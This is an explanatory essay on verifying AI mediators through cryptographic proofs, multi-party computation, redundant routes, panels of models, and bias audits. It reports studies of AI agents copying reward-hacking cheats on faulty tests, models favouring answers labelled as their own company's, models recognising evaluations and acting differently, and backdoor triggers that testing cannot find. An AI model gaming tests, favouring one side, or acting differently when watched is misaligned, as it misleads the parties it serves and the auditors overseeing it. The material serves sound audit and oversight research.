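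A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer that runs software in encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. When the software starts, the hardware signs a digest of it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A party can compare this digest with that of a version an auditor has examined. The operator also can't see the parties' limits, so it would find them harder to sell. But the digest covers only what the software loads at the start, so if the operator can add instructions later, the software has to report those too.

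This protection now has little effect on speed if the system is configured well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same chips with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed, and a badly configured one lost 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection can withstand an attack. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that users have to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's built-in software. They also have to trust that the chip resists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

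*Verified inference* doesn't require trusting a chip. The operator seals the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and attaches to each reply a proof that the sealed model produced it. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the weights. Running a model mostly involves adding up very long lists of products, and Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) how to check such a sum without repeating it. For a billion terms, the checker asks about 30 questions, each based on a new random number, and each answer halves the remaining problem. The checker will almost certainly catch a false total.

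Producing the proof is much harder than checking it. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes up about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about 17 seconds. That is also the maximum request size, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), so a long letter from each side would be too much. The same article reports that the system doesn't cover replies in which the model picks words at random.

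*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system that handles up to 16,384 tokens and covers random choices. Proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving a mediation with 200 such requests would cost about $13, far less than an hour of a lawyer's time. However, the proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. It also needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and that version's most likely next token differs from the original's at about one position in seven.

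Checks that need less computation also prove less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a check that adds only about 1% to the time a model takes to reply, but doesn't prove that the whole calculation was correct.

| Method | Extra cost of running the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | 1–3% if well configured | Users must trust the chip and its maker |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Short texts only, no random choice of words |
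| Sable | 41 to 50 times the running time | Doesn't keep the weights secret |
| *TensorCommitments* | About 1% | Doesn't prove the full calculation |

### When one word is the price

Researchers designed most of these proofs to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model. That swap changes nearly the whole calculation, so checking random samples of it will reveal the change. Random samples could miss a mediator's steering, which may require changing only one number.

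Song's system covers hidden instructions as well as the model, which makes it attractive for mediation. But at its default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass the check. Lowering the limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and would still allow 20 changed words in a 200-word proposal, when changing "80" to "90" takes only one. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't prevent. FlashProve has a related gap because, as Solberg notes, each of its proofs checks a single token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

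An operator can also steer an agreement without changing any words. Because the model's choice of words is partly random, the operator can generate ten proposals and send the one it likes best, with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the user supplies. In a mediation, both parties should contribute to that number, because otherwise the mediator could let one of them choose it.

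A proof can show that the operator used the same sealed instructions in every case without revealing them, so they might still tell the model to favour sellers. The operator could address this by publishing the instructions or letting an auditor read them. The parties' own statements are harder to deal with, because the buyer can't check a proof about a proposal if that requires reading what the seller said in confidence. Either an auditor has to check the proof, or each party has to seal its statements and the proof has to show that the model read those statements and nothing else.

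Even then, the model may have read something false. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider could steer an AI agent's next actions by fabricating results from its tools, such as a search. If the operator gives the mediator an invented list of recent sale prices, a proof will show only that the model processed the list correctly.

### Doing without the mediator

If the parties can write their rule as a formula, they may not need a mediator to apply it. In *secure multi-party computation*, several participants calculate a result from their private numbers without showing them to one another. Andrew Yao started the field in 1982 with a problem about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. A buyer and a seller have the same problem when they want to know whether the buyer's limit is above the seller's.

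One simple method uses three computers under separate control. Each party splits its limit into three random parts that add up to the limit, and sends one part to each computer:

| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's limit | 25 | 71 | −36 | 60 |
| Buyer's limit | −12 | 48 | 64 | 100 |
| Sum | 13 | 119 | 28 | 160 |

Each computer announces only its sum. The three sums add up to 160, and the price is half of that, 80. No computer learns either limit (real systems use much larger random numbers). But if Computer B announces 139 instead of 119, the price becomes 90. B can do this without any information about the buyer or the seller. More elaborate methods can detect the false sum.

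Under the midpoint rule, parties who reach a deal gain little secrecy, because each can work out the other's limit from the price. This simple method reveals the limits even when there is no deal. If the buyer's limit were 55, the sums would total 115, and the seller could subtract her own 60. A more complex calculation can first test whether the limits overlap and produce a price only if they do, so parties without a deal learn only that their limits don't overlap. It can also round the price to the nearest 10, so the seller would learn only that the buyer's limit was between 90 and 110.

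The parties still need verified keys, because a mediator that carries their messages could otherwise run a separate calculation with each of them. Ferreira and Weinberg mention that these methods are often very complex, and that many assume most participants are honest, an assumption that fails if one person can pose as many. They also mention that a participant may quit partway through, perhaps after learning the result before the others do. A fine can discourage quitting, as it does for unopened seals.

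None of this helps when the mediator has to notice that a seller cares more about a quick sale than about the price, because no one can write a formula for that in advance.

### Fair wording and hidden preferences

Every method here checks either that a text is the same as an earlier one or that a known program produced it. Even a fair paraphrase differs from the original, so a mismatch doesn't show that the mediator distorted the message. If the mediator moves the seller's collection date to the last line of a summary, she can refuse to sign the summary, but she may not foresee how the buyer will read it. A vague remark such as "there is other interest" has no original to compare it with. A proof would confirm that the approved model wrote the remark, even if the remark was misleading.

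A proof also can't show that a model is impartial. If training gave the model a preference for sellers, every proposal of 90 will come with a valid proof, and so will a proposal that follows a command hidden in the seller's documents. The proof still helps find the cause of the bias. If it covers every word and the prices still favour sellers, the operator didn't swap the model or edit its replies, so the parties can concentrate on the model's training, its instructions and the documents it read.

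## Does using several mediators help?

To help check whether a model favours sellers, which cryptography can't reveal, a buyer could ask a second model what price it would have proposed. Extra mediators can also carry copies of one message, and the receiver can easily spot a changed copy because all the copies should be identical. Bias is harder to detect by comparing mediators' proposals, because honest mediators often propose different terms and biased ones can propose the same terms.

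### One message, five routes

Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, describe a system for AI agents that send messages through outside companies able to read and change them. A *route* is one way of delivering a message, such as one company's relay service. With five routes, the system works like this:

1. The sender writes one message, puts it in a standard format so that every copy is identical, and computes its digest.
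2. The sender transmits the message and the digest by three routes, and only the digest by the other two.
3. The receiver compares the digests. If at least three of the five match, the receiver accepts that digest. A route that delivers nothing in time still counts as one of the five.
4. The receiver takes the message from any route whose full copy matches the accepted digest. If no three digests match, the receiver rejects the message.

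Suppose the seller offers 80 and one of the five routes changes this to 90. The buyer gets four matching digests and one that differs, so he reads 80. The dishonest route can compute a correct digest for its altered message because this requires no secret key. Only the majority protects the buyer, and this protection fails if three routes deliver the same false message.

The system therefore works only while attackers control fewer than half of the routes. Broken routes reduce the number of attacker-controlled routes it can tolerate. If two routes deliver false digests and a third is offline, only two correct digests arrive and the buyer has to reject the message.

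The number of routes matters less than what they have in common. A *shared-failure group* is a set of routes that one cause could compromise together. If all five routes run through one provider, anyone who breaks into that provider controls every copy. If the sender splits them 2, 2 and 1 among three providers, no provider controls more than two, so the buyer still gets the right message if one provider is dishonest. But any two providers working together would control a majority.

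Lun and colleagues tested the system on AI agents that wrote code and answered multiple-choice questions. With no defence, attackers who altered the messages succeeded in 90–100% of coding tasks in one realistic set-up. With five routes, they succeeded in 0% of tasks when they controlled one or two. In the test that let them control three or more, they succeeded in 100%. Lun and colleagues point out that this pattern follows from the voting rule, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly.

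They also say their tests did not examine whether routes are independent, since all five ran on the same underlying service. They consider this the most important open problem. Two companies may rent the same equipment from a third without telling their customers, and routes that look separate would then fail together.

A digital signature reveals a change even on a single route, so parties who have each other's verified keys don't need this system. Parties who don't could send their public keys once by all five routes and sign everything afterward. They would then need an honest majority only during the key exchange. Parties with a true sole mediator have no second route, so they can't use this system or exchange keys this way.

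### A second opinion

Now suppose two mediators each hear both sides, and both have promised to split the difference. One announces 80 and the other 90. When a single mediator announced 90, the buyer could explain it by assuming that the seller's limit was 80. He can't explain both prices this way, because the seller's limit would have to be both 60 and 80.

He knows that something is wrong but not who is responsible. Either mediator may have broken the rule, or both may have followed it and the seller told one that her limit was 60 and the other that it was 80. To rule out conflicting reports like these, each party can seal its limit once, and both mediators can check the limit they are told against that seal.

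A third mediator can break the tie. If the prices are 80, 80 and 90, and most of the mediators are honest, the parties can tell that the one that gave 90 misapplied the rule.

Mediators who use their judgement will rarely name the same price, so the parties need another way to combine the answers. The median, or middle value, works well. Suppose two honest mediators propose 78 and 82, and a third that favours sellers proposes 95. The average is 85, but the median is 82. With one biased mediator out of three, the median always falls within the range of the two honest proposals, however extreme the third is.

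### When one cause tilts them all

Suppose each mediator has a 10% chance of steering toward the seller. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two out of three do so is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The vote cuts the risk from 10% to 2.8%. But if all three mediators run on the same model and the tilt comes from its training, either all of them will steer or none will, so the risk stays at 10%.

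Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared cause tilts every mediator, and that each also has enough risk of its own (about 5.3%) to bring its total to 10%:

| Number of mediators | Independent causes | Partly shared cause | Fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

In the middle column, no number of mediators can bring the risk below 5%. Going from one mediator to three achieves most of the risk reduction possible with a vote, and adding two more lowers the risk only slightly further.

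How likely the mediators are to share a preference depends on where it comes from. Three companies with separate owners are unlikely to have the same commission, but they may still use the same model. Their mediators will also read the same documents, so an instruction hidden in the seller's letter would reach all three, though some models may resist it better than others.

### How similar are different models?

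Several studies suggest that hiring mediators that run on different companies' models helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the mistakes AI judges made when picking the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

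A standard formula converts such a correlation *ρ* into the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these three, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 votes. Judges from different leading companies were about as similar to one another as three of Google's models were.

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The models' average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and by the same formula even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In every test, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel.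 Hard questions explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions, which matters for mediators that assess each side's case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models make similar errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typical of human forecasters, though the models tested are now several generations old.

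Better models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

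Mediators' preferences may matter more than their factual errors, and there is some evidence that models share preferences too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the agreement is legitimate, since every employer should rank a poor match for the job low. But all 43 models that Aldahoul and colleagues surveyed also leaned toward the same US political party, and applicants' fit for a job doesn't explain that.

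None of these studies measured how models divide a bargaining range. Two models could make the same legal mistakes and still propose different prices as fair. But parties who use three leading models shouldn't assume that the three judgments are independent, and they should treat a unanimous proposal as weaker evidence of fairness than it appears.

Adding weaker models may make the mediators' errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without the small models. The parties are better off with good mediators that differ from one another, but these are hard to find.

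### Advisers with opposite biases

If every available mediator has some bias, the parties may prefer mediators with opposing biases. Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), studied a similar choice, in which a decision-maker consults two experts, one after the other, who know more but want something different. In their model, consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. In the opposed case, the experts may reveal everything they know if they have a chance for rebuttal.

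The sale shows why this is plausible. If one mediator favours sellers and says that similar items sell for 90, a mediator that favours buyers has a reason to correct it, while a second one that favours sellers does not. The buyer can also learn from what each mediator concedes. If even the one that favours sellers concedes that the item is worth at most 85, and the one that favours buyers concedes that it is worth at least 75, the buyer can reasonably look for a price in between.

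Shared biases are less of a problem when the advisers speak at the same time. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that two advisers who both know the truth and lean the same way can reveal it fully if the decision-maker believes whichever report leans less in that direction. Suppose two mediators know that a fair price is 80, and both would like a higher one. If the parties always use the lower of the two figures, neither mediator gains by saying 90 while the other says 80. This method fails if both say 90, as two copies of one model probably would.

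When a deal covers several issues, the parties can do better still. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two advisers can then generally reveal everything, however strongly their aims conflict with the decision-maker's. The decision-maker uses each adviser only on matters where that adviser's interests match its own. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a budget for education, the military and healthcare, where one analyst wants more for education and the other wants more for the military. The policymaker sets the education budget using only the second analyst's report and the military budget using only the first's, and gives the rest to healthcare. In a sale, if one mediator wants a high price and another wants early collection, the parties could ask each about the issue it has no stake in.

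Limits on the possible outcomes can break this method. If the total budget is 100 and the two reports call for 70 on education and 50 on the military, they can't both be right. The policymaker needs a rule for resolving such conflicts, and that rule may give an analyst a reason to lie. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no rule can get the analysts to reveal the whole truth. A bargaining range has limits too, so opposed mediators may help without revealing everything.

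These results mostly assume that the decision-maker knows how each adviser is biased. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, allow uncertainty about both the direction and the size of each bias. They show that if advisers can reveal everything here, they can also do so under a rule that punishes small discrepancies only slightly, which is useful because honest advisers make small mistakes. The decision-maker still has to know the range of directions in which each adviser might lean, and parties often don't know that much about an AI.

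People also do worse than the theory predicts. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested such situations in a laboratory. Advisers exaggerated and usually revealed only part of what they knew, and the people they advised relied on rules of thumb that were not always sensible.

If the parties choose which side an AI favors, they know the direction of its bias. They could appoint one AI to argue for the buyer and another for the seller, and let each answer the other before a third proposes terms. But this can't expose a mistaken belief that all three models share.

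### Do mediators learn bad habits from each other?

Letting mediators read each other's work creates another shared cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents working on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve properly.

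In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

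Two explanations fit these results. Agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and the record also showed them a method that got past the test. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted", which supports the first explanation, but many also copied it when it was labeled "rejected", which supports the second.

Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped, mostly when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

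These were programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. A mediator that favours one side is not necessarily breaking an explicit rule, so the percentages don't apply directly to mediation. But a mediation service might well keep a shared file of past cases marked "settled" for its mediators to consult. If one mediator closed a deal by hinting at a nonexistent rival bid, the file would record that hint as a success. One result suggests handing new cases to a fresh mediator with only written notes. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those who hadn't seen one), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

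Mediators should therefore start each case fresh and seal their proposals before seeing anyone else's. They can debate afterward. The parties then get both independent first opinions and rebuttals.

### More copies of every secret

If a buyer tells three mediators his limit and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If a single shared cause made all three leak together, the chance would stay at 5%. So although independence makes a biased majority less likely, it also makes a leak more likely, because only one mediator has to reveal the limit. Relaying messages by several routes has the same drawback, since three of MIRROR's five routes carry the full text.

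A colluding seller has to win over two of three mediators to control their vote, but only one to learn the buyer's limit. If she then overstates her own limit to all three, even the honest mediators will arrive at the inflated price. The three matching prices would reassure the buyer even though he had lost almost all of his gain. Sealing both limits at the start would prevent this.

More mediators also mean more proposals to argue about. Both sides might have accepted 80 from a single mediator, but if three mediators suggest 76, 80 and 88, the buyer may insist on 76 and the seller on 88. The parties can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to use the median.

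A party that can choose among proposals gains even if every mediator is honest. Suppose honest proposals are equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 90. A single proposal averages 80, but the highest of three averages 85, so a seller who could pick would gain 5 on average. Choosing the mediator in advance causes a similar problem, because a party with many cases can learn which service tends to favor it. The parties could instead agree on a list of mediators and draw from it at random.

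### Who chooses between the accounts?

A median works for a price, but not for an agreement that covers ten issues or for two conflicting accounts of what the seller said, so somebody has to choose. In the Colombian study, for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the models gave the right answer, so the difficulty was knowing which one to believe.

Another AI is a poor choice for judging the mediators' proposals unless the parties have tested it against known answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would make the same mistake. Some judges overrated models from their own company the most. If two of three mediators share a training bias with the judge, the judge may confidently reject the only fair proposal.

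A human can decide instead, but whoever picks the winning proposal has much of the power the parties wanted to take away from a sole mediator. An app that collects the proposals has similar power, because if both parties see the results only through the app, it could show the buyer three false prices of 90. Each mediator should sign its proposal with a key the parties have verified, so that the parties can count the votes themselves.

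When a dispute is about facts, another source of information may help more than another mediator's opinion. In *Mediated Cheap Talk Design*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022) find that a mediator can achieve a much wider range of outcomes by hearing from two informed people, such as a car's seller and a technician who tested the car, than by hearing from one. If a seller lies about a rival bid, three mediators who have only her word for it will all be wrong, but a single mediator who can also ask the rival bidder may discover the lie.

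## Can steering be measured from outcomes?

A single agreement provides almost no evidence of whether the mediator steered it. If the mediator promised only to use good judgement, it could have arrived at any price in the bargaining range without steering. A thousand agreements would provide more evidence, provided that nothing other than the mediator explains the pattern in their prices.

### 78,950 used cars

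Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied 78,950 negotiations handled by 119 human mediators at six used-car auction houses. When the bidding fell short of the seller's secret minimum, a mediator employed by the auction house carried offers by phone between the seller and the highest bidder. A mediator at the 75th percentile was 22% more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th. The mediators' effects on price were small and could have been due to chance.

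That doesn't prove the mediators had no effect on prices. An earlier draft, *Mediation in Bargaining* (2020), reports that the data could reveal price effects of about 5%, or roughly $280 on an average car. A mediator who moved every price by $100 would probably have gone unnoticed.

The draft also recounts a real conversation in which the seller asked for $3,200 and the mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600. The buyer refused to pay more than $3,200, and the mediator then told each side that the other had accepted. The final price was what the seller had asked for, so the lie doesn't appear in the sales data. If the buyer had offered $3,400, the same lie could have cost him $200.

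Comparing mediators also requires that their cases be similar. The draft treated the choice of mediator as nearly random, but the 2021 version found that the choice depended partly on the car, the buyer and the seller. Larsen and colleagues therefore adjusted for these differences. They also shuffled the mediators' names among the cases to see how much the mediators would appear to differ by chance alone. Software allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can run it on the same case twice with no memory carried over from the first run.

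### The same traveller, two messages

In a *paired test*, a researcher runs the same case twice and changes one feature. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) uses this method to measure how an AI travel agent's sales messages affect bookings. In one run, a language model instructed to maximise commission plays the agent and writes a message recommending a travel package. The other run uses a plain template that gives the package, the total price, the commission rate and any extras.

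Another model plays the traveller. It reads each message separately and rates how well the package fits, how trustworthy the advice is, and how risky and urgent the purchase feels. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the package's price and its value to the traveller, then decides whether the traveller accepts. Liu tried two models as the reader:

| | Qwen reader | Llama reader | Llama reader, larger sample |
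|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 143 | 143 | 270 |
| Accepted only with the commission message | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Accepted only with the plain message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in acceptance (percentage points) | +7.69 | +3.50 | +2.96 |
| *p*-value | 0.003 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |

The *p*-values come from the *exact McNemar test*, which ignores every pair in which the traveller made the same decision twice. With the Qwen reader, that leaves 13 pairs. If the choice of message made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, is

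2 × (13 + 1)/2¹³ = 28/8,192 ≈ 0.003

The Llama reader's first five pairs all went the same way. The probability of that happening by chance is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so five pairs are too few to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger sample had eight such pairs, which was enough.

The travellers were simulated, and Liu doesn't claim that real customers would respond in the same way. The test used only borderline cases, where a message could plausibly change the decision, so 7.69 points is not the effect on all customers. The messages also differed in more than the commission motive, so a chatty recommendation from an agent on a flat fee might have raised acceptance just as much. And because the package stayed the same in both runs, the test couldn't detect an agent that recommends the wrong package. A similar test of a mediator would examine how it words an offer but not which offer it chose.

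### Testing a mediator

One adaptation is to swap the parties' labels. Suppose the seller is a company that sends the mediator 500 cases a year. An auditor runs the case once with the company's name on the seller's side and once with it on the buyer's side, keeping everything else the same. If the price is 84 the first time and 76 the second, the name shifts the price by 4 in favor of whichever side has it.

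*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of AI agents that graded answers. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them at random with the names of four models, so a fair grader would have picked each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers labelled as an Anthropic model's 37% of the time and those labelled as a comparable OpenAI model's 26% of the time. On another set of questions, the bias disappeared when the instructions told the agent to load only the questions and answers. A mediator probably shouldn't see the parties' names unless it needs to know them.

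Another adaptation changes only the incentive. The auditor runs a case twice, with instructions of the same length that mention either a 5% commission or a flat fee. A similar test can reveal a model's own preferences. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In each bet, the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without a bet, so an unbiased model would favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so about 90% of the time and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet, which no single estimate could disprove because the bias was visible only across many answers.

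An auditor can also submit invented disputes with a known fair answer. If the mediator has promised to split the difference between 60 and 100, one price of 90 is enough to prove a breach. When a group can't choose between two options and asks the mediator to pick at random, each should win half the time. Betley and colleagues gave models this task with pairs of leisure activities. GPT-5.5's choices correlated at 0.82 with its stated preferences. When the model could use a clock as a source of random digits, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often read the time before deciding which digits meant which activity. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. If a mediator tosses a coin to decide whose offer goes first, the parties should agree beforehand on what heads and tails mean.

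Auditors can measure what a mediator says as well as the final terms. In another of these experiments, a user with an interesting job was considering a duller one at another company and asked for relevant research. One paper suggests that employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the new job was at Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. An auditor could measure selective relay in the same way, by comparing how often a mediator passes on a fact when it helps one side and when it helps the other.

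| Test | What it can reveal | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented dispute | A misapplied formula, or a preference for buyers or sellers | One party, if it can open accounts for both sides |
| Label swap in an invented dispute | Favour toward a named party | One party, in the same way |
| Label swap in a real dispute | The same, with realistic material | An auditor who can read both sides' statements |
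| Change of incentive | The effect of a commission or another aim | The operator, or an auditor who can change the instructions |

An operator that tests its own mediator could publish only the flattering results, so someone else should choose the test cases. An auditor can take real cases from logs and rerun the mediator on them, but the rerun is reliable only until the mediator writes something different from the original. After that, the parties' recorded replies are responses to a different message, and the auditor has to simulate what the parties would have said.

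### How many cases?

Suppose an honest mediator would give the seller her preferred delivery date in 50% of cases, and a biased one does so in 55.5%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.555 and *p*₂ = 0.5, the top of the fraction is about 3.9 and the bottom is 0.003025, so *n* is about 1,290. The auditor needs that many cases from the mediator and as many again from a neutral one, or 2,580 in total. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple both numbers. If the auditor knows that the fair rate is exactly 50%, as in a random choice, about 650 cases from the mediator are enough.

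Few mediation programmes could supply so many comparable cases, and a treaty between two governments or a merger between two firms supplies only one. LaFree and Rack's *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* covers small claims in Albuquerque in 1990–91, with 154 mediated cases and 312 that a court decided. Even against a known rate of 50%, 154 cases would reliably reveal a bias only if it were about 11 percentage points or larger. The company with 500 disputes a year would need more than two and a half years to collect 1,290 cases.

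Paired runs need far fewer cases because both runs in a pair use the same case. In TourMart, the Qwen reader changed its decision in about 9% of pairs. At that rate, roughly 230 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 5.5 points. The two governments could therefore test the mediator on a few hundred invented treaties before they hire it, though it may treat their own treaties differently.

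### What counts as neutral?

A sceptic can object that nobody agrees on what a neutral mediator would do. TourMart shows that even a plain statement of facts can favour an offer. After reading the plain template, the Qwen reader gave the package's fit an average rating of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the Llama reader gave it an average of 0.60. Liu concludes that "neutral disclosure" isn't neutral, since its effect depends on who reads it.

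Label swaps partly avoid this problem. The fair price, whatever it is, shouldn't change when two otherwise identical parties exchange names. But a swap reveals only a bias that depends on the names. A model that always favours sellers would give 90 both times and pass. To detect that bias, the auditor would have to swap the buyer's and seller's arguments and circumstances, but few real disputes are symmetrical enough for this.

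Some features may also legitimately affect the outcome. If the mediator gives a large company a better price, it may have assumed that the company has other buyers, which would be relevant in a real negotiation. The auditor can state the company's alternatives in both versions, so that the name adds no legitimate information.

### When the model recognises a test

A mediator that recognises an audit could behave well during it and differently afterwards. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The study did not measure whether models recognise tests unprompted or behave differently when they do.

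The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. In the giraffe experiment, telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias. Claude Opus 4.7's bias fell almost to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversed.

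An audit may therefore find no bias because the mediator recognized that it was being tested, but recognition is unlikely to explain a bias that the audit does find. The auditor can make recognition less likely by mixing invented disputes into a service's ordinary cases or by rerunning real ones. Real material doesn't fully prevent recognition, though. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with new ones from the model under test, and how test-like the conversations seemed still depended on which company's model had written the original.

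### A bias that appears only when the stakes are high

A mediator might be fair in thousands of small claims and favour one side only in a billion-dollar merger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how hard it is to find such behaviour by sampling. If the triggering condition occurs in a fraction *ε* of test cases, an auditor needs

*m* ≥ ln(1/*η*)/*ε*

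cases to keep the risk of never encountering it down to *η*. If one case in 1,000 is large enough to trigger the bias, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The 1,290 cases from the earlier calculation would have a 28% chance of including none. And seeing one is not enough, since a single agreement proves so little.

An auditor can invent high-stakes cases instead of waiting for them, which works if high stakes are what trigger the bias. But the trigger could be a particular client, or a phrase that an operator plants in the file, and the auditor would have to guess it. Srivastava proves, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that someone with a secret key could hide a trigger that no practical amount of outside testing would find. This is a worst case that requires deliberate design, so it matters most to parties who distrust the operator.

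For an ordinary learned bias, the auditor can raise the stakes gradually, from $10,000 to $10 million to $1 billion, and check whether the results change. The largest cases are the hardest to make convincing, because a real merger comes with thousands of pages of documents, and a model may recognise a three-page imitation as a test.
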